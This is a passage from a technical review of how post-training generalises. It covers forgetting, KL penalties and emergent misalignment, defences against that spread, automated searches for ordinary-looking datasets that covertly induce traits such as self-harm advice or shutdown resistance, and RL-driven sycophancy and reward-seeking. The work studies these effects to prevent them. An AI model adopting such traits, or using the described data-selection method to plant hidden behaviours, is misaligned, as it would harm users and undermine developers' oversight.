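Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this picture into theorems. In their simplest case the two skills produce entirely different outputs, and the model already represents both correctly. Only b, the share of outputs that come from the old skill, can change. Supervised training on new examples then has the loss

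ln [1/(1 − b)],

which is smallest at b = 0. The old skill disappears although nothing was wrong with it. For reinforcement learning they use a target that gives the old skill a share a, and the divergence

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln [(1 − b)/(1 − a)],

which is smallest at b = a. They extend both results to overlapping bell curves. There, reinforcement learning also disturbs the shape of the old curve, by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the two.

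The comparison changes both the direction of the divergence and the target, because only the reinforcement-learning target contains the old skill. With the same target, supervised training would also settle at b = a. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove this for supervised data that includes old examples. If old examples make up 20% of the data, the old skill keeps a 20% share. The ideal outcome therefore depends on whether the target includes the old behaviour, and the direction of the divergence affects only how training gets there. This is the staged-projection result with old examples in place of the old requirement.

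The experiments don't fit their account of reinforcement learning, in which the KL penalty puts the old skill into the target. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and saw little forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the penalty coefficient β at 0.05 and at zero, and got similar results except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. The theory also doesn't model prompts, whereas in these experiments the old skills apply to prompts that don't appear in the new training. Of the three explanations, on-policy data has the most direct support, because both research groups varied whether the data was on-policy while keeping the task fixed. Why on-policy data protects behaviour on other prompts is still unexplained, as Shenfeld and colleagues say of their own results.

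### Training without a KL penalty

Practitioners disagree about whether to keep the penalty. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, describe it in one passage as widely adopted in early algorithms and in another as typical of current ones. Many of the GRPO experiments in earlier sections kept it, but at a β of only 0.001. DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, omits it on the view that such models need to move far from where they started.

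Leaving out the KL penalty can be risky. Ma and colleagues used PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on conversation and on programming. Without a penalty, reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as divergence from the reference model rose sharply. With a penalty, training was stable but reward levelled off early. In their alternative method, the reference model is prompted to correct each answer as lightly as possible, and the model is then trained towards the corrected version if it earns a higher reward. Both reward and divergence kept rising with this method. Shenfeld and colleagues' runs without a penalty didn't collapse, but they used different algorithms and tasks, so the two results don't show when a penalty is necessary.

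Without the penalty, the objective no longer selects an I-projection. If rewards are 1 and 0, every distribution over correct answers has the same expected reward, so the objective does not favor the one closest to the reference model. Minimum-KL updating then describes at most a tendency of the training process, and the exp(−D) law and the other exact predictions are not guaranteed to hold.

PPO and similar methods limit how much each update can change the model, but they measure that change from the latest version, so each update in effect resets the reference model, as a new stage does. If rewards are normally distributed, the divergence of an exponential tilt grows with the square of λ, so ten updates of 0.01 nats in the same direction move the model 1 nat from where it started.

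## Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

Forgetting is one way that training on some prompts can change a model's answers to others. A stranger one is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples from one field starts giving harmful answers in fields the examples didn't cover. Minimum-KL updating predicts no such spread if it works on each prompt separately, but a large one if the prior is over the characters a model might be playing.

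### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

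*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls in which the effect did not appear. One trained on secure code, and the other trained on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a computer security class. The educational control is more informative because the assistant still wrote insecure code and only the user's request changed.

Other researchers have since found the effect in reasoning models and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, according to Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Even training on examples of harmless cheating on tasks, or of unpopular aesthetic preferences, can cause it.

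Kaczér and colleagues also measured this effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets, each with 6,000 good answers and 6,000 subtly bad ones. A second model scored Qwen's answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Before this training, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions.

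| Training topic | General questions, after good examples | General questions, after bad examples | Training topic, after bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.3% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| Law | 0.3% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Medicine | 0.0% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Security | 0.1% | 26.3% | 16.8% |

After training on bad legal or security advice, the model was misaligned more often on general questions than on the topic it was trained on. This is partly because about a third of its legal answers and 44% of its security answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as misaligned. The control, training on good, secure code, also had a small effect on this model, so it is not a perfect baseline. Each figure comes from a single training run.

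### One rule, two priors

Suppose a language model can play an ordinary character or a malicious one, and the malicious one has a prior probability of 0.1%. The ordinary character writes insecure code in 5% of its answers to coding requests and the malicious one in 90%, so an insecure answer is 18 times as probable under the malicious character. The developer now requires the model to write insecure code.

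If the model draws a new character for every conversation, conditioning on an insecure answer raises the share of malicious characters from 0.1% to 1.8% in coding conversations. The share stays at 0.1% in all other conversations, because they are independent of the coding ones.

If the model instead draws one character and keeps it in every conversation, the effects of the examples accumulate. One insecure answer raises the malicious share to 1.8%, two raise it to 24.5%, and three raise it to 85.4%. The same character then answers questions about medicine and relationships.

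Both results are I-projections. In the version with a single draw, requiring three insecure answers moves the distribution 7.07 nats from the prior. A distribution that met the requirement but kept malicious characters at 0.1% would be 8.98 nats from the prior, because ordinary characters rarely write three insecure answers in a row. Minimum-KL updating therefore raises the probability of malicious characters, although the constraint applies only to code.

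A KL penalty corresponds to the version with a new draw each time, because the penalty measures divergence prompt by prompt and a language model's conversations are independent once its weights are fixed. A prior with a single draw describes an observer who doesn't know which character the whole model has. Training might still behave as if it had such a prior, because every answer depends on the same weights, but this is an analogy that doesn't follow from the formula.

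The single-draw version is very sensitive to weak evidence. The table shows how many independent examples would raise the probability of the malicious character from 0.1% to at least 50%.

| How much likelier each example is under the malicious character | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 18 times | 3 |
| 1.5 times | 18 |
| 1.05 times | 142 |
| 1.01 times | 695 |

Taken literally, this account predicts more misalignment than was observed. After thousands of insecure answers, the malicious character should have nearly all the probability, but GPT-4o was misaligned on only about a fifth of the selected questions.

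Adding a third character can correct the prediction. This character is a careless programmer who writes insecure code 90% of the time but is otherwise decent, with a prior probability of 0.4%. The coding examples are equally probable under the careless and malicious characters, so training on them preserves the odds between the two, as Jeffrey's rule preserves proportions within a cell. The shares approach 80% careless and 20% malicious, however long training continues. This would explain why training on bad code changes other behaviour less than training on bad legal advice in Kaczér and colleagues' results, because decent people write insecure code by accident more often than they give harmful legal advice. The explanation is reasonable, but the priors were chosen after the results were known. A real test would have to estimate them before training.

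### Characters inside the network

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their evidence comes from models' behaviour, generalisation and internal workings. The arithmetic above is stricter than their proposal because it treats the characters as exact hypotheses with exact prior probabilities.

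*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides the best internal evidence. It compares models before and after fine-tuning by using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features. Several of the features that changed correspond to misaligned characters. One of them, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Kaczér and colleagues report that steering these features in an already fine-tuned model removes about 85% of the misalignment.

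Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy. A direction becomes active before the model begins its answer, so it can be used to predict the character of that answer. This is roughly what one would expect if something like a choice of character came first and the words followed from it.

Such features show that many answers depend on a shared internal quantity, but not that this quantity behaves like a probability or that each training example changes it by the right likelihood ratio. Training could increase a single quantity that controls hostility because doing so lowers the loss, without the network representing any set of characters.

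*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found the effect in models that had never had safety training, so erosion of safety training can't be the whole cause. It also found that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. A mixture of characters easily explains this quick reversal, provided the original character still has some probability.

Training can also improve behaviour it did not target. *beneficial rl*, a study from OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train truthfulness, fairness, risk awareness and similar traits in realistic health, science and education situations. Performance improved on over 80% of more than 50 separate benchmarks, compared with a baseline that used the same amount of compute. A character shared across tasks would produce this improvement, but so would anything else shared across tasks that makes answers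 better.

Some researchers doubt that characters are the right unit of analysis. The forum essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls the theory incomplete for both present and future models. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, prefers to describe models by the computations that influence their actions in particular contexts. One such pattern might be "hide the flaw from the user", which could operate in both code and medical advice without the rest of a villain's personality. This view would also predict that behaviour spreads more selectively.

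### Penalising change on other topics

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. It did learn only that when they added a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, measured on other topics.

According to Kaczér and colleagues' account of this work, the narrow solution needs a larger change in the weights than the broad one and is less stable. A little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment spread again.

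A model with two adjustable numbers, one general and one medical, shows how a broad change can be easier than a narrow one. The model starts with 0.1% bad answers on every topic. Raising the general number by one unit adds 2 to the log odds of a bad answer on all topics, while raising the medical number by one unit adds 1 on medical questions only. To bring bad medical answers to 50%, training has to raise their log odds by 6.9, which takes 3.45 units of the general number alone or 6.9 units of the medical number alone.

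Gradient descent moves the general number twice as far as the medical one, because it has twice the effect on the loss. The general number therefore accounts for four fifths of the increase. On other topics, the log odds of a bad answer rise by 5.5, which takes the rate of bad answers from 0.1% to 20%. A strong penalty on other topics would keep the general number from changing. The medical number would then have to produce the whole increase, and the total change in the weights would be 2.2 times as large.

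The broad solution therefore changes the weights less but diverges more from the original model in KL. On medical questions, both solutions are 2.76 nats from the original model. On each question about anything else, the narrow solution is at zero and the broad one is at about 0.88 nats. The supervised fine-tuning loss doesn't count those 0.88 nats unless a penalty is added.

The example doesn't fully explain the fragility. If a developer removed the penalty and trained the narrow model until 90% of its medical answers were bad, the share of bad answers on other topics would rise only to about 0.6%. Something else presumably pulls a real network towards the broad solution, perhaps the greater stability that Soligo and colleagues observed.

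Changing the pace of training doesn't seem to help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of the 29 learning schedules tested on one model and one topic gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. A schedule couldn't help in the two-number example either, because it changes the size of the steps but not their direction.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to prevent this kind of spread when alignment data is limited. A simple KL penalty on the alignment data did better than more sophisticated methods, and adding that data to the training mix wasn't enough on its own. They still found a consistent trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the model aligned. Exact minimum-KL updating has no such trade-off when the new task and the alignment data use different prompts, so the trade-off is a sign of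 how much the two share inside the network.

### A penalty that covers only the training prompts

Kaczér and colleagues measured their KL penalty on the bad examples themselves. In the two-number example, this penalty is the same for the broad and narrow solutions, because both give the same answers to medical questions, so it can only make the model learn less of either. A penalty measured on other topics discourages any spread to those topics without penalising changes to the medical answers.

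The measured effect was still large. The table shows averages across the four datasets. "Selected good examples" and "random good examples" both add harmless data equal to 5% of the training set.

| Defence during training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
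| Steering with an "evil" vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90% and misalignment on the training topic by almost half. Some of the fall in the general rate must come from learning less, and the results on the training topic allow a rough estimate of how much. The penalty reduced the rise in log odds on that topic by about 23%. The same proportional reduction on general questions would have given a general rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 1.6%.

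So the penalty did more than slow everything down. This may be because becoming hostile in general also changes many word choices in the training texts that have nothing to do with the bad advice. Those changes would add to the penalty without lowering the loss. A fair comparison would stop ordinary training when it reached 19% on the training topic and then measure the general rate, but Kaczér and colleagues didn't report one. They also didn't test a penalty measured on unrelated prompts, so we can't tell from their table which placement is better.

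The KL penalty also interfered with learning the intended task. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved between 30% and 38% of these problems. With the penalty, it solved at most 1%, no better than before training.

This failure is more severe than the penalty's weight would suggest. Suppose a token has an original probability of one in a million but is always correct in the training data. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, as in the experiment, and D(model||reference) and the ordinary loss are both averaged per token, the total is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of about 69%. An exact optimiser would so have learned most of the new algebra. The cause may be how the program scaled the two terms, or that gradient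 descent stopped well short of the optimum.

On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with one. How much a KL penalty lowers accuracy seems to depend on how improbable the right answers were before training, as one would expect.

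Steering with an evil vector adds the "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards, so the weights don't need to change to produce the hostility. It prevented almost all of the spread, which supports the idea that bad advice and general misalignment share an internal direction. But it also prevented much of the narrow learning on three of the four topics, and in the mathematics experiment the model scored 38% after strong steering, far worse than with no training.

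The selected good examples gave the best balance. Kaczér and colleagues took several deliberately misaligned models, none trained on the dataset under test, and looked for ordinary answers to which these models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. They dropped refusals because including many of them made the model less coherent. In terms of characters, they chose the examples with the highest likelihood ratios in favour of the good character. A hundred such examples are stronger evidence for the good character than a hundred that any character might have written, although the method would work just as well if the selected answers merely pushed the shared weights back.

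### Giving the bad examples a reason

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave during training and removes it afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues used the line "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The model still trains on the same bad answers, but they now follow from the instruction.

Betley and colleagues' educational control had the same structure, except that the user's request gave a reason instead of an instruction. Either one makes bad answers much weaker evidence about character. Suppose an ordinary character given the instruction answers badly 80% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time. Each bad answer is then only 1.125 times as probable under the malicious character, so three of them raise that character's probability from 0.1% to 0.14% instead of to 85%.

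This closely resembles the Monty Hall problem, in which the evidence from an open door depends on how Monty chose it. Likewise, an insecure program is weak evidence about its author if the reader knows that a teacher asked for it. Minimum-KL updating on each prompt separately cannot account for this difference, because it leaves unrelated prompts unchanged whether or not the examples include a reason for the insecure code.

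A simpler explanation needs no inference about sources. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer 1% of the time without the instruction and 50% of the time with it. Raising that probability to 100% takes 4.6 nats without the instruction but only 0.7 nats with it. The model has less to learn when the instruction is present, so its weights move less and its behaviour on other topics changes less.

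An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing two sets of training prompts that make a bad answer equally probable before training. One set would give an innocent reason for the answer, for instance by asking for a flawed program to use in a class. The other would not excuse it, and might instead start the program in a way that leads naturally to the flaw. If only the amount to learn matters, both sets should reduce the spread equally. If what the model learns also depends on why the answer was given, the set with the innocent reason should reduce it more.

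The results for inoculation are mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced general misalignment by about two fifths and kept nearly all of the narrow behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues found it more effective in the 32-billion-parameter version, but there it also blocked the narrow behaviour. This may be because the larger model associates the bad answers more strongly with the instruction, and so stops giving them when the instruction is absent.

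### Searching for side effects

Researchers found the early cases by accident or built them by hand, so it is hard to know whether they are isolated cases. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search and collected 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. They also mention that, outside the laboratory, a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

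A dataset qualified if it caused the behaviour, looked like ordinary training data, and gave readers no reason to expect the effect. One search method used a language model to write short descriptions of possible datasets and other models to score the results, then repeated the process with slightly changed versions of the best descriptions. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite real examples so that training on them made the target behaviour more likely. A typical dataset had about 150 examples. The searches used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets also caused the behaviour in larger models and in other model families.

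To check that the effects are surprising, Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to choose the behaviour that a dataset would cause. Across 64 datasets of varying difficulty, the researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, though larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

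One of the methods has an exact counterpart in the arithmetic of characters. It starts from a standard dataset and scores each answer y to a prompt x by

ln P(y | x, with an instruction to have the trait) − ln P(y | x),

then keeps the answers with the highest scores. This is the log of how much likelier the answer is under the character. If each of 150 answers is just 5% likelier, the character's share goes from 0.1% to 60%. No reader would notice a 5% difference in a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. But this method did better on simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, than on the open-ended behaviours, so the arithmetic isn't a general recipe for side effects.

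The collection proves that ordinary-looking data can have hidden effects, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the search kept only the successes. To qualify, a dataset needed only to raise the behaviour just above the original model's range of statistical error. The final check used a better judge but scored the same stored answers, so some of the weakest entries may have qualified because of lucky samples.

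Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, start with two models without knowing what has changed. Their program gives both models the same prompts, grouped by subject. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from each group and proposes a difference. Another language model then tries to use that description to tell which model wrote new answers, without seeing the models' names. The program keeps a difference only if it passes a statistical test that allows for the number of attempts.

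To test the program, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. The program identified the personality in every run, and from 65% of the groups of prompts unrelated to it. An instructed personality is easier to detect than the effect of training, because an instruction can affect every answer.

They then looked at real changes. Training Llama-3.1-8B on another model's reasoning produced verifiable differences in 108 of 135 groups of personality questions. Editing facts in a model, a much narrower operation, produced them in 41. On prompts about people and social groups, however, the edited model differed in 37 of 50 prompt groups and the reasoning model in 25. The differences were often slight. For the edited model's personality questions, the description ranked a random pair of answers correctly about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing.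 Even so, a narrow intervention can evidently change behaviour elsewhere, and a developer who tests only the edited facts would miss those changes.

### Traits that the reward does not mention

Reinforcement learning can spread behaviour through correlation, as a tilt towards more links can make answers longer. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the exact rule for a single update. Let ω be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, and s the amount of some trait in the answer. The average of s changes by

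Cov(ω, s),

the covariance under the old model. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For an exponential tilt, ω is exp(λf)/Z. On a prompt that minimum-KL updating leaves alone, ω is 1 for every answer, so the covariance is zero.

To see the rule in practice, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When it was right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The reward favoured following suggestions because a model that can't do the sum gets only a quarter of the questions right by guessing among four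 options, but half of them right by following suggestions that are correct half the time.

The covariance closely matched the measured change, but this was guaranteed because the equation is an identity that holds for any update. Computing ω also requires the updated model. The experiment confirms that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate the terms, but it doesn't let us predict which traits will spread to new prompts.

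*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to a forecast. Its equation gives the log odds of a behaviour based on how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The developers fitted one constant on a single run, then predicted how much each reward component would improve across 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. They could also predict from measurements taken before training whether a given misbehaviour would increase or decrease under different reward functions.

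In these equations, a behaviour's advantage is given. *Physics of RL* examines what happens when a way of thinking is useful in many tasks at once. In its toy model, a language model can solve each task with a task-specific skill or by reasoning about what will earn reward. Both improve with practice, and practice on one task partly carries over to others.

Suppose the specific skill improves at a rate of 1 in its own task and doesn't carry over to others, while reasoning about reward improves at only 0.05 per task but carries over completely. With one task, the specific skill improves 20 times as fast. With more than 20 tasks, reasoning about reward improves faster in every task. The essay's hypothesis is therefore that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even when it starts out rare. Its author warns against taking the details seriously, and the model leaves out the possibility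 that the specific skills also help with reasoning about reward.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes such arguments measurable. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

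The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that a variety of tasks favours reward-seeking does not follow from exact minimum-KL updating. With a fixed reward and a fixed β, the optimum for each prompt depends on that prompt's answers and their rewards, so adding other tasks would not change the share of reward-seeking answers to that prompt. An experiment that varied only the number of tasks, and trained long enough to approach the optimum on each, could therefore show how much of the spread of reward-seeking comes from the objective and how much from the weights the tasks share.
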